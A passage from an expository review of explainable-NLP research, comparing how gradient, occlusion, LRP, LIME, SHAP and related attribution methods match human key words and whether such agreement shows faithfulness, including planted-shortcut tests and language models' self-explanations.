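Either way, LRP's 0.74 suggests that the fault lies mainly with the gradient and not with what the LSTM learned. If the LSTM had ignored the marked words, it would be odd for LRP to rank one of them first in three quarters of the posts. LIMSSE's 0.76 is independent support, because LIMSSE uses only the network's outputs and never touches the gates. Someone who had tried only gradient methods might have wrongly concluded that this LSTM relied on strange words. (Poerner and colleagues trained one network of each type, so some of the difference between the GRU and the LSTM could also be due to the particular training run.)

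The gradient norm varies even more, from 0.07 on the LSTM to 0.74 on the CNN. Poerner and colleagues blame its poor results on its lack of a sign. The missing sign probably matters less on the CNN, because only the windows with the strongest responses affect the output. Most other words have a gradient of zero, so ranking by size alone still tends to find an important word.

### A study in which gradient norms did well

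Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, ranked the methods differently. They used the sentence pairs of e-SNLI, the film reviews and a set of tweets labeled for sentiment, and trained BERT, a CNN and an LSTM on each dataset, with five training runs per network. They measured mean average precision, which doesn't require choosing how many top-ranked words to count. They explained the correct label for every test text, including those the classifier got wrong.

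These are their results for BERT:

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.615 | 0.188 | 0.726 |
| Gradient-times-input, averaged | 0.356 | 0.118 | 0.620 |
| Gradient-times-input, L2 norm | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 |
| Occlusion of one word | 0.537 | 0.091 | 0.710 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.745 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.511 | 0.168 | 0.716 |
| Random scores | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |

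The best method scores about 47% of the way from chance to perfect on e-SNLI and on the tweets, but only 12% of the way on the film reviews, where people marked a small part of a long text.

Both versions of gradient-times-input multiply each entry of a word's embedding by its gradient. The first averages the products, which is the dot product divided by the number of entries, so it ranks words exactly as ordinary gradient-times-input does. The second takes the L2 norm of the products, which is never negative and can be large even when the products cancel out. For products of 3 and −3, the average is 0 and the norm is about 4.2.

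The "gradient-times-input" that did best here differs from the method that scored 0.80 on Poerner and colleagues' GRU. The latter is in the "averaged" row, and on e-SNLI it is only slightly better than chance.

Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging over so many values smooths out the differences between words. Their results for the plain gradient cast some doubt on this, because averaging the slopes gave 0.614 on e-SNLI and taking their norm gave 0.615. Such close scores would make sense if the software removed the signs of the slopes before averaging them. The damage would then come from positive and negative values canceling out rather than from averaging itself.

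They also tested the same networks without any training, a baseline that few other studies include. With the gradient norm, untrained BERT scored 0.255 on e-SNLI, which is below chance, so trained BERT's 0.615 depends on what it learned. The LSTM, however, scored 0.410 untrained and 0.502 trained. The untrained LSTM may score this high because its gradients tend to be larger for words near the end, and e-SNLI annotators often marked words in the second sentence. On the film reviews, the LSTM scored 0.108 trained and 0.106 untrained, both above the chance rate of 0.079, so training added almost nothing to the agreement.

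Atanasova and colleagues concluded that agreement with people and faithfulness are separate properties. To test faithfulness, they masked more and more of the top-ranked words and measured how well the classifier still performed, so a lower score means a more faithful ranking. For the CNN on tweets, sampled Shapley values agreed with people slightly better than the norm version of gradient-times-input did (0.789 versus 0.774). But Shapley values scored 65 on the masking test, far worse than gradient-times-input (36) and also worse than a random ranking (56).

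### A study that recommends removing words instead

In *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) trained BERT to detect misogyny in English and Italian tweets. They recommended SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion (SOC), an occlusion method that also varies the words around the one it removes. They found gradients and integrated gradients unreliable.

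This study has no hit rate and no k. It also has no annotators, because the human expectation in it is the authors' own. They judged explanations of individual texts, some of which they wrote themselves. One is "You are a smart woman", which BERT wrongly classified as misogynous:

| Word | Change in probability if deleted | Gradient | Integrated gradients | SHAP | SOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | −0.001 | 0.11 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
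| are | +0.011 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| a | 0.000 | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| smart | +0.008 | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| woman | −0.476 | 0.27 | −0.20 | 0.78 | 0.52 |

SHAP and SOC clearly single out "woman". The gradient scores "smart" almost as high as "woman", although deleting "smart" changes almost nothing. Integrated gradients rank "are" highest.

At k = 1, however, the gradient would get a hit here. The paper prints four English texts that BERT classified as misogynous, and in all four the gradient and SOC have the same top token, which is also the token whose deletion lowers the probability most. Integrated gradients have a different top token each time. On these four texts, then, the gradient would get as many top-1 hits as SOC. Attanasio and colleagues object to how the gradient treats the remaining words, since it spreads its scores widely and can't show that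 a word counts against the label.

Four texts are far too few for a ranking, of course. Attanasio and colleagues themselves list a systematic evaluation with annotators as future work.

### A test with nouns that point the wrong way

Ding and Koehn (2021) studied language models, which predict the next word, and took the correct answers from grammar. For example, "the consultant that loves the parents" needs a singular verb. On top of each language model, they added a small classifier that predicts only "singular" or "plural" or, in other texts, "masculine" or "feminine". If the prediction is "singular", a method passes when its top-scored singular noun scores higher than its top-scored plural noun. This is like using k = 1 within each group of nouns and ignoring all other words. A random ranking passes about half the time.

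The study compared gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of 30 copies of the text with random noise added to the embeddings. The table shows two of the study's four datasets.

| Texts | Language model | Gradient-times-input | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper sentences, singular or plural | LSTM | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
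| | QRNN | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| | Transformer | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Longer documents, masculine or feminine | LSTM | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| | QRNN | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| | Transformer | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

(A QRNN combines word windows with a gated memory, like the QGRU and QLSTM. The Transformer is the type of network that BERT belongs to.)

Gradient-times-input was below chance for the LSTM on all four datasets, which fits its 0.14 in the newsgroup test. In Ding and Koehn's tests, though, integrated gradients helped a great deal. Ding and Koehn used 100 steps, twice as many as Poerner and colleagues, but the networks and tasks also differed, so the number of steps may not explain the different results.

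The results also changed with the size of the network. When Ding and Koehn trained a three-layer QRNN to imitate the four-layer one, the pass rate of integrated gradients on artificial sentences testing grammatical number rose from 0.80 to 0.98. They advise users to test a method on the exact model they want to explain.

A higher pass rate didn't always come with more stable scores. On artificial sentences about gender, SmoothGrad raised the QRNN's pass rate from 0.24 to 0.79. But when Ding and Koehn swapped nouns for others of the same gender (such as "grandmother" for "aunt"), the scores before and after the swap had a correlation of only about 0.2 with SmoothGrad, compared with 0.57 with gradient-times-input.

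### Which differences explain the conflict?

| Study | Task | Model | Measure | k | What came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poerner and colleagues | newsgroup topics | GRU, LSTM, CNN and two hybrids | top-1 hit rate | 1 | LIMSSE, LRP, DeepLIFT |
| Atanasova and colleagues | sentence pairs, film reviews, tweets | BERT, CNN, LSTM | mean average precision | none | gradient norm, norm version of gradient-times-input |
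| Attanasio and colleagues | misogyny in tweets | BERT | authors' judgement of single texts | none | SHAP, SOC |
| Ding and Koehn | number and gender agreement | LSTM, QRNN and Transformer language models | top matching noun above top non-matching noun | 1 per group of nouns | SmoothGrad, integrated gradients |

The type of network has a large effect, but it can't explain why gradient norms do worse in one study and better in another, because both studies included a CNN. On the newsgroup posts, the CNN's hit rates were 0.79 for gradient-times-input and 0.74 for the gradient norm, a difference that could be due to chance. On e-SNLI, the CNN's average precision was 0.435 for gradient-times-input and 0.600 for the gradient norm.

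A better explanation may be that some tests favor methods with signed scores, which show whether a word counts for or against a prediction. In Ding and Koehn's test, a plural noun may strongly affect the prediction "singular" by counting against it, and a method fails if it ranks that noun first. A gradient norm has no sign, so it can't make this distinction, and Ding and Koehn report that norms did much worse in their preliminary experiments. In e-SNLI, people marked words that matter for the relation between two sentences, and it is often unclear whether a single word counts for or against "contradiction". A signed method may rank such a word last. This doesn't change the score at k = 1 if another marked word comes first, but it lowers the average precision.

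The sign can't be the only factor. Most of the marked words in a tweet labeled negative should count toward that label, yet the norm also beat ordinary gradient-times-input on the tweets (0.815 versus 0.736 for the CNN). Misclassified texts may have contributed, because Atanasova and colleagues kept them and the CNN's F1 score on the tweets was only 0.73. Rescoring only the correctly classified tweets would show how much this matters. Changing only the annotators' instructions can also reverse a ranking, as Chiang and Lee showed for the gradient norm and integrated gradients.

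The studies agree more closely that methods that remove many combinations of words usually match people at least as well as ordinary gradient-times-input. LIMSSE beat it on all five of Poerner and colleagues' networks, and LIME and sampled Shapley values both beat it on all three tasks with BERT. In Kamp and colleagues' 2023 comparison, LIME and SHAP were among the methods closest to people. Attanasio and colleagues' preference for SHAP over integrated gradients is consistent with this, though it is much weaker evidence. The conflicting results are those for the gradient norm, so "gradients versus removing words" is a misleading summary of the dispute.

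### Crime reports, where almost nothing matched

Kreiss, Wang and Potts (2020), in *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives*, found hardly any relationship between attributions and human marks. They collected 1,821 short crime stories from US local news sites. At least five people read each story and used a slider to rate how likely the main suspect was to be guilty and how guilty the story's author seemed to think the suspect was. For each rating, the readers highlighted the text that explained it, often choosing words such as "allegedly", "accused" and "said".

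The researchers trained versions of BERT to predict the average ratings and applied integrated gradients. The correlation between the size of a word's attribution and how often people highlighted it was r = 0.07, so one measure accounts for about half a percent of the variation in the other (r² = 0.005).

Several features of the study lower this number. Kreiss and colleagues compared each word's average across the whole collection, not its ranking within a story. A word like "knife" could be decisive in one story and irrelevant in the next, and averaging hides this. The readers also agreed little with each other. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16 for their own view of the suspect's guilt and 0.08 for their judgment of the author's view, so no method could have matched all of them well. The models had also learned little, since their squared error in predicting the readers' own view was only 7%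 to 13% lower than that of always guessing the average rating.

The correlation is also slightly less encouraging than the rest of the analysis, but words that people highlighted more often than chance received significantly higher attributions.

Kreiss and colleagues think the model probably did use different words from the readers, though they can't rule out errors in integrated gradients. They point out that training on the highlights as well as the ratings improved the predictions, so the highlights seem to have contained information that the model wasn't using before.

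### Language models that pick their own key words

Since then, many people have started using general language models as classifiers. They describe the task in a prompt, and the model outputs a label. They can also ask it which words in the text support that label. Brandl and Eberle (2024) compared words selected this way with human key words in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. The current version of their study covers Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

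They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, for which chance is 0, and used only texts that the model had classified correctly.

| Task | Kappa between the model's words and human key words |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of English film review snippets | about 0.4 to 0.6 |
| News articles, signs of physical or sexual violence in forced labor | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| News articles, signs of excessive overtime | 0.21 to 0.48 |
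| News articles, signs of abusive working and living conditions | 0.19 to 0.27 |
| News articles, signs of abuse of vulnerability | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Evidence for or against claims about climate change | 0.12 to 0.24 |

Agreement was highest for short texts with obvious key words. The news articles are long, averaging 945 tokens. Violence and overtime have more distinctive vocabulary ("sexual", "hours") than abuse of vulnerability. The best model's score of 0.24 on the climate claims is less bad than it looks, because agreement among the human annotators was only 0.36.

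The results for film reviews are within or somewhat above the range of kappas (0.34 to 0.47) that Chiang and Lee got for gradient methods on snippets from the same collection. The comparison is rough because the annotators and snippets were different and Chiang and Lee kept the best of three kappas per snippet.

Brandl and Eberle also applied LRP and gradient-times-input to the language models but did not calculate kappa for them. They compared which kinds of tokens each source selected and how masking those tokens affected the model's answer. The attributions often gave their highest scores to tokens with no meaning of their own, such as the marker for the beginning of a text. In the news articles, they also gave high scores to dates, names of news agencies and pieces of web addresses. Whenever the marker ranked first, it would count as a miss in a top-1 hit rate, even though the model needs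 such markers to process its input. Anyone who calculates hit rates for these models must therefore decide whether to exclude the prompt and its markers from the ranking. This question hardly arose with the newsgroup networks.

In the masking test, the words the models selected did better than those from either attribution method, at least for the first few words masked. But the comparison somewhat favored the models' selections. These had no order, so Brandl and Eberle ranked them by how much masking them changed the model's answer, while the attributed words were masked in the order the attribution methods gave. Masking the selected words in random order had a smaller effect.

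Other studies of models' own explanations have found similar gaps between agreement with humans and accuracy about the model. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) tested three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on two classification tasks. The words the models selected correlated highly with human judgements but did not always describe the decision process fully or accurately. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025), models asked to name the most important words often chose words from the prompt that described the labels. Those words would count as misses in a comparison with human key words, whether or not they accurately explained the model's decision.

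*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) instead tested whether models could edit a text so that their own decision changed. Larger models succeeded more often, and their edits were more likely to fall on evidence that people had marked. But when the prompt guided the models with rationales, the edits moved closer to the human key words and became less faithful to the models' own decisions.

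## Does a high hit rate show that a method reports what the classifier used?

Researchers who treat a high hit rate as a sign of faithfulness rarely spell out their reasoning. Written out, it would go roughly like this:

1. People marked the words that justify the label.
2. The classifier relies on those words.
3. A faithful method therefore ranks those words first.
4. This method ranks those words first.
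5. So this method is faithful.

A hit-rate study measures only statement 4. Statement 1 is roughly true, allowing for careless workers and differing instructions. Statement 2 is an assumption that most such studies never test.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if the first four statements are all true. Statement 3 describes only what a faithful method would do. If unfaithful methods also tend to rank the marked words first, we can't use a high hit rate to distinguish them from faithful ones.

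### Does the classifier rely on the marked words?

A classifier can reach the right label for reasons that no annotator would give. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a version of BERT on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test with questions about documents. It answered 65.7% of the questions correctly. When they replaced every question with an empty string, BERT kept its original answer in 64.0% of all cases and in 68.4% of those it had originally got right. In most of these cases, its confidence fell by less than 0.1.

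People would usually mark part of the question as important, so a faithful attribution for this classifier could easily differ from their markings. But Ju and colleagues didn't check how often people can guess the answer without the question. Their result also shows only that BERT could give many of its answers without the question. The question may still have influenced BERT when it was included.

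Carton and colleagues tested the assumption more directly. They deleted the words people had marked as key and measured how far the probability of the classifier's original prediction fell. For RoBERTa, the average fall was between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the dataset, so its predictions often depended on the marked words, but not always. The falls were much smaller for logistic regression (a linear classifier) and random forests (which combine many decision trees).

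In one e-SNLI pair, a man "sits" on a couch in the first sentence and is "laying" down on it in the second. The annotator marked only those two words. Deleting them lowered the probability of RoBERTa's prediction by 0.999, but deleting everything else lowered it by 0.998. The prediction evidently depended on both the marked words and some of the others.

A classifier's accuracy doesn't reliably show how much it depends on the marked words. RoBERTa's accuracy leveled off after about one pass through the training data, while its dependence on those words kept fluctuating. The problem also affects newer models. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *From Plausible to Actionable* that large language models may keep predicting a sentiment after every sentiment word is removed from the text.

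Establishing statement 2 for each text before calculating a hit rate would require knowing which words the classifier used. Anyone who knew that could compare the attribution with those words directly, without annotators.

### What a high or low hit rate rules out

The table shows the hit rate to expect depending on whether the classifier relies on the human-marked key words and whether the method is faithful.

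| | Faithful method | Unfaithful method |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier relies on the human key words | high | low if the method picks words more or less at random, high if it favors words that go with the label |
| Classifier relies on other words | low | low if the method picks words more or less at random, high if it favors words that go with the label |

A high hit rate rules out only one of the four combinations, a faithful method applied to a classifier that relies on other words. A low rate rules out only a faithful method applied to a classifier that relies on the key words. Neither rate shows whether the method is faithful. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, makes the same point about explanations that look unreasonable, which may result from a fault in either the model or the explanation method.

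The cases in the unfaithful column can occur in practice. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, altered BERT classifiers for sentiment and sentence pairs so that gradients highlighted the first word or words like "the", while 98% to 99% of the predictions stayed the same.

The score also depends on the classifier, even when the method stays the same. With the gradient norm on e-SNLI, Atanasova and colleagues found that attributions agreed better with people's for BERT and the CNN than for the LSTM. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, reports the objection that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests only the classifier's accuracy. That objection seems too strong, because the LSTM classified the pairs slightly better than the CNN (an F1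 of 0.79 versus 0.77), yet its attributions agreed less with people's. Hit rates also depend on the method, ranging from 0.07 to 0.76 on Poerner and colleagues' LSTM.

### The "Kolstad" case

The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup posts that Poerner and colleagues used, and 11 of those are in the electronics group. With 20 groups, chance would put fewer than one of the 13 in each group on average, so the name is a strong cue for a network to learn.

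The post in their example comes from Joel Kolstad and has a subject line about measuring distance by radio. LRP marked the surname as evidence the CNN used for "electronics", but the annotator didn't mark it. If the CNN relied mainly on the name, a faithful method would rank "Kolstad" first and score a miss, while a method that wrongly ranked "Radio" first would probably score a hit.

Poerner and colleagues say only that networks "probably" learn the name. They don't report testing this on the post, for example by deleting the name and running the CNN again. The post's header contains the name twice, so the 13 occurrences may come from only six or seven posts. It is therefore uncertain how much the CNN relied on the name.

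A few cases like this could change a ranking. On the CNN, for example, LIMSSE leads LRP by only four or five posts. We don't know whether names like "Kolstad" caused this gap, but a handful of them would be enough to produce it, even if LRP were the more faithful method.

The 2021 version of the benchmark leaves out the headers, which removes many of these names, but odd cues in the body of a post and suppressor variables remain. Annotators would have no reason to mark these either.

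### Matching people without consulting the classifier

Conversely, a method can have a high hit rate even if it contains no information about the classifier. Suppose someone ranks the words in film reviews using a fixed list of emotional words. The ranking would be the same if a coin toss replaced the classifier. The expected hit rate would also stay the same, even if the reviews that the coin "misclassified" were dropped, because that would remove about half of the reviews at random.

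A linear model trained separately on the same labeled texts is a more sophisticated version of the word list. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, used such models to study explanations by DeepSeek-R1, a large language model. For each text, Patil multiplied each word's TF-IDF value by its coefficient, kept the three, five or seven highest-scoring words, and checked whether DeepSeek-R1's explanation mentioned them. Patil says this measures agreement with an outside source of evidence, not faithfulness to the language model's reasoning.

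Patil also removed the linear model's top supporting words from news articles and ran DeepSeek-R1 again. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 84.75%, compared with 85.37% after removing random words. The linear model's top words therefore made little difference to DeepSeek-R1's accuracy, perhaps because each article contained plenty of other evidence of its topic.

A linear model trained on film reviews would probably give large coefficients to words like "awful" and "superb", which annotators also tend to mark. It would be easy to measure how well such a model matches human key words, but neither Poerner and colleagues nor Atanasova and colleagues include this baseline in their tables. They compare the methods with random scores, which are much easier to beat. If a separate linear model scored 0.80 on the newsgroup posts, for example, LRP's 0.85 on the GRU would look much less impressive.

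Image classification has a similar problem. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* repeats a warning that people can't tell by eye whether a highlighted outline depends on the model or comes from an edge detector, a program that finds the borders of objects. Someone who sees the outline of a bird may readily accept it as the reason for the label "bird".

### How much evidence is a hit?

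Hits still have some value. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) concludes that metrics focused on plausibility provide no useful information about a model's inner mechanism, because people's prior knowledge is independent of the model. This goes too far. The human marks are independent of the model, but the attribution scores usually aren't, so a match between the two can be informative.

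How informative it is depends on the alternative. Suppose that the classifier's most influential word is a human key word in 74% of texts, so a perfectly faithful method has a top-1 hit rate of 0.74. Compare it with a method that picks words at random and one that picks words related to the label without consulting the classifier. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (probability of a hit if the method is faithful) / (probability of a hit under the alternative)

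| Method | Assumed probability of a hit | How far one hit favors the faithful method |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.74 | |
| Random | 0.10 | 7.4 to 1 |
| Picks label-related words | 0.70 | 1.06 to 1 |

Someone who starts out thinking a method is equally likely to be faithful or random should be 88% confident that it is faithful after one hit. If the alternative is a method that picks label-related words, the same hit raises confidence from 50% to only 51%.

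Testing more texts makes it much easier to rule out a random method, but only slightly easier to distinguish a faithful method from one that picks label-related words. With 74 hits in 100 texts, the evidence against a random method is overwhelming, but the odds favoring the faithful method over the other are still only about 1.5 to 1. Thousands of texts could distinguish a hit rate of 74% from one of 70%, but this would help only if we knew that a faithful method should score 74%. Nobody knows how often the classifier's most influential word is a human key word. If it were 70% of the time, the two methods would have the same expected hit rate, so no number of texts would distinguish them.

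Ju and colleagues partly defend the check. They argue that gradient and deletion methods don't use human marks, so if the scores resemble the marks, one can see the resemblance as coming from the classifier's own reasoning. This is a fair point, and it makes these methods very different from a word list.

But a match can also come from the classifier without reflecting how it handled the particular text. On e-SNLI, attributions for Atanasova and colleagues' LSTM matched the human-marked words better than random scores did even before the LSTM was trained, so its design alone produced some agreement. A method that runs the classifier on each word by itself and ranks the words by the result would probably rank "awful" and "superb" highly and match people well. Yet it would only show how the classifier responds to one-word texts, which could be quite different from how it used those words in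 a full review.

### When comparisons between methods are safe

Poerner and colleagues argue, in defense of their automatic tests, that an imperfect answer key makes absolute hit rates unreliable but still allows methods to be compared. In one of these tests, a method gets a hit if its top word is a noun with the right grammatical number, although "few" is also a reasonable clue that a plural verb will follow. But they object to human marks, because a good method should reflect what networks attend to rather than what people attend to. One could still defend human marks in the same way, since every method is scored against the same imperfect list.

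A simple model shows when this defense works. Let a be the share of texts in which a method finds the classifier's most influential word, u the share in which that word is a human key word, and v the share of the method's wrong picks that are human key words. If these shares don't depend on one another,

hit rate = a·u + (1 − a)·v

If methods A and B have the same v, the difference between their hit rates is

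(a for A − a for B) · (u − v)

The more faithful method therefore has the higher hit rate as long as u is larger than v. In the table, A finds the classifier's most influential word in 90% of texts and B in 50%.

| Situation | u | v for A | v for B | Hit rate of A | Hit rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both make more or less random errors | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| B's errors favor label-related words | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
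| Both methods' errors favor label-related words, and the classifier mostly uses other words | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The comparison ranks the methods correctly in the first situation and incorrectly in the other two. When the methods make different kinds of errors, the less faithful one can get the higher hit rate because its errors happen to fall on words that annotators marked. When the classifier relies mostly on words that people don't mark, the comparison can rank the methods incorrectly even if their errors are alike, because a faithful method reports the unmarked words.

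Real methods seem to make different kinds of errors. In Kamp and colleagues' noun phrases, gradient-times-input often selected "the" where the plain gradient selected the noun. So even if both methods were wrong about the classifier equally often, the plain gradient would get more hits.

### Do agreement and faithfulness go together in practice?

If faithful methods usually matched people better, hit rates would still be a useful shortcut. The evidence so far is mixed.

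*ICE* (2026), which proposes a faithfulness test for explanations of large language models, finds no such relationship on e-SNLI. For each text, the researchers measured how much the attributed tokens overlapped with the human key words, then compared this overlap with a separate faithfulness score. The correlation was between −0.04 and 0.04 for every model, and model sizes ranged from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. With about 400 texts per model, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 or more, so a weak relationship remains possible. Even a correlation of 0.14 would mean that one measure accounts for only 2% of the variation in the other.

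This analysis compares texts, however, while a hit-rate study compares methods. One method could be both more faithful than another and closer to people's choices on average, even if the two scores aren't correlated across texts. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Fayyaz and colleagues in which attributions were more faithful than explanations that language models gave when prompted, and also agreed better with human key words.

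Atanasova and colleagues' results are mixed on whether agreement with people goes with faithfulness. On e-SNLI, the norm version of gradient-times-input agreed best with people for BERT and also did well on their faithfulness test. But most methods got their best faithfulness scores on the CNN, while agreement with people was highest for BERT. For the CNN on tweets, sampled Shapley values matched people well but did badly on the masking test.

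Sometimes an odd-looking attribution is wrong. *ICE* describes four cases in which a gradient method selected "a" instead of a sentiment adjective like "gorgeous". These attributions got the lowest possible score on both versions of the paper's faithfulness test. An annotator would have rejected them too, so the check against human key words would have been right here.

### Jacovi and Goldberg's case and the replies to it

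Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should use neither human judgement nor correct labels. Their main reason is that anyone who could judge an explanation wouldn't need it. They add that, for similar reasons, nobody can supply correct explanations to test against.

They even reject better human performance as evidence that an explanation shows what the model used. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show what the model had used.

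This imaginary system would also do fairly well on hit rates. Most studies drop misclassified texts, so the system would highlight only content words. In the earlier example of a 21-token text, random content words had a top-1 hit rate of 0.33, compared with 0.19 for random tokens.

Jacovi and Goldberg list Poerner and colleagues' paper among those that conflate plausibility with faithfulness. This seems a bit harsh, since Poerner and colleagues say that explanations should reflect what the network attends to, and they used the human marks only "for reference". Jacovi and Goldberg put Mohseni and Ragan among the researchers who don't say which property they evaluate. That is fair, as Mohseni and Ragan say their benchmark evaluates "the quality or human interpretability" of explanations, which could mean either property. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of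 Explainable AI* (2018) is more specific. It calls such benchmarks valuable for judging whether explanations are meaningful to people, and cites evidence that models answering questions about images don't attend to the same parts of an image as people do.

The weakest part of the case is probably the claim that someone who could judge an explanation wouldn't need it. People can know one fact about a classifier without understanding the rest, for instance because they planted a cue in its training data, and they can test an attribution against that fact. This doesn't justify testing attributions against human key words, because annotators usually know nothing about the classifier.

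The published replies mostly defend something narrower than the claim that agreement shows faithfulness. Ju and colleagues grant that agreement can be informative, but conclude that human marks shouldn't serve as the correct answers in a quantitative test. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that people can't understand an explanation unless it is plausible to them. It also notes that some researchers accept approximate explanations if these give particular users enough understanding for a particular task. These points explain why people might want plausible explanations without giving any reason to believe that such explanations are faithful.

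Herrewijnen and colleagues also want to assess whether explanations help people act, not just whether they are faithful. But they insist that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". They cite studies in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the prediction was wrong, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's worry about the judge who trusts a convincing explanation. They object to treating one person's explanation as the standard, since people can have different good reasons for the same label.

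The same two researchers, Jacovi and Goldberg, made the most substantial revision. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and propose that an explanation should also fit what people take it to mean. Shanklin and colleagues develop this idea, pointing out that highlighted words can be read as a claim either that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it.

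In the review where either "superb" or "brilliant" is enough for a positive label, a method might highlight only "superb". That highlight is wrong if it means that the prediction depends on "superb", because "brilliant" would produce the same label without it, but right if it means that "superb" is enough for the label. People therefore have a legitimate part in deciding what a highlight means, but they can find out whether it is true only by running the classifier on the review without "superb", or on "superb" alone.

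## How can faithfulness be tested without human key words?

There is nothing wrong with counting hits. The trouble lies in the list of marked words, because nobody knows whether the classifier relies on them. Suppose researchers could replace that list with the words the classifier really does use. In the formula from the previous section, the classifier's most influential word would then always be on the list (u = 1) and a wrong pick never would be (v = 0), so

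hit rate = a·1 + (1 − a)·0 = a

where a is the share of texts in which the method finds the most influential word. The hit rate would then measure faithfulness directly. Researchers have obtained such lists by planting words in the training data and by using classifiers simple enough to read. Other tests need no list, because they delete the selected words and measure how the output changes.

### Planting a shortcut

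Bastings and colleagues teach a classifier a shortcut, then check which methods find it. Their shortcuts use invented tokens, such as #0 and #1, that occur nowhere in the original texts. There are three kinds:

- With a single-token shortcut, #0 means that the text belongs to class 0, and #1 means that it belongs to class 1.
- With a token-in-context shortcut, #0 and #1 count only if another invented token also occurs in the text.
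- With an ordered-pair shortcut, both #0 and #1 occur, and whichever comes first gives the class.

The two-token shortcuts imitate cues that real classifiers learn. Earlier studies found that when a film review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT's prediction depends little on the rest of the review, and the "3" alone gives no information about the film.

To make a planted example, Bastings and colleagues take a text from the dataset, insert the tokens at random positions and set the label according to the shortcut. These examples make the dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also insert one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the classifier can't treat a lone token as a cue. They use three datasets: short film review snippets (SST-2), film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labeled as toxic or not.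 They train a BERT and an LSTM on each of the nine combinations of three shortcuts and three datasets.

They then checked that the classifiers had learned the shortcut. On test texts containing the shortcut, accuracy averaged more than 99.9% and never fell below 99.7%. Classifiers of the same design trained only on the original data got 50% on those texts, no better than chance. The ordinary words are therefore useless for predicting these labels, so the first classifiers must have used the planted tokens. On unmodified texts, learning the shortcut lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, so these classifiers still worked for the original task.

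When ordinary words point to the same class as the shortcut, they may also contribute to the prediction. Bastings and colleagues repeated the test on texts where the shortcut contradicted the original label, and the results were very similar.

They score each method by precision at k, where k is the number of planted tokens (one or two). They also report the mean rank, which is how far down the ranking one must go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. The table shows precision averaged over the three datasets. Random tokens score between 0 and 0.10.

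| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients (mask baseline for BERT, zero for the LSTM) | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
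| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

On BERT, the gradient norm finds nearly all of the planted tokens, while gradient-times-input finds fewer than half. On the LSTM, gradient-times-input does better than the norm with every kind of shortcut. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, may make its gradients less noisy.

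The mean rank helps explain the precision scores near 0.5. On long reviews with an ordered pair of planted tokens, the gradient norm has a precision of 0.52 on the LSTM but a mean rank of 50, because it usually puts one planted token at the top and the other dozens of places lower.

Testing only single tokens would have been misleading. Gradient-times-input found the single token in the LSTM's texts every time, but for tokens in context in long reviews, its precision fell to 0.35 and its mean rank was 212, worse than the 161 for random scores. This may be because one of the two tokens tended to get a negative score.

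Gradient-times-input had a perfect score for single tokens on Bastings and colleagues' LSTM, but a top-1 hit rate of only 0.14 on Poerner and colleagues' LSTM. Bastings and colleagues' version differs in having an attention layer that combines the network's outputs at every position, so gradients have a shorter route back to each word. This could account for some of the difference in scores, but nobody has tested both LSTMs on the same texts.

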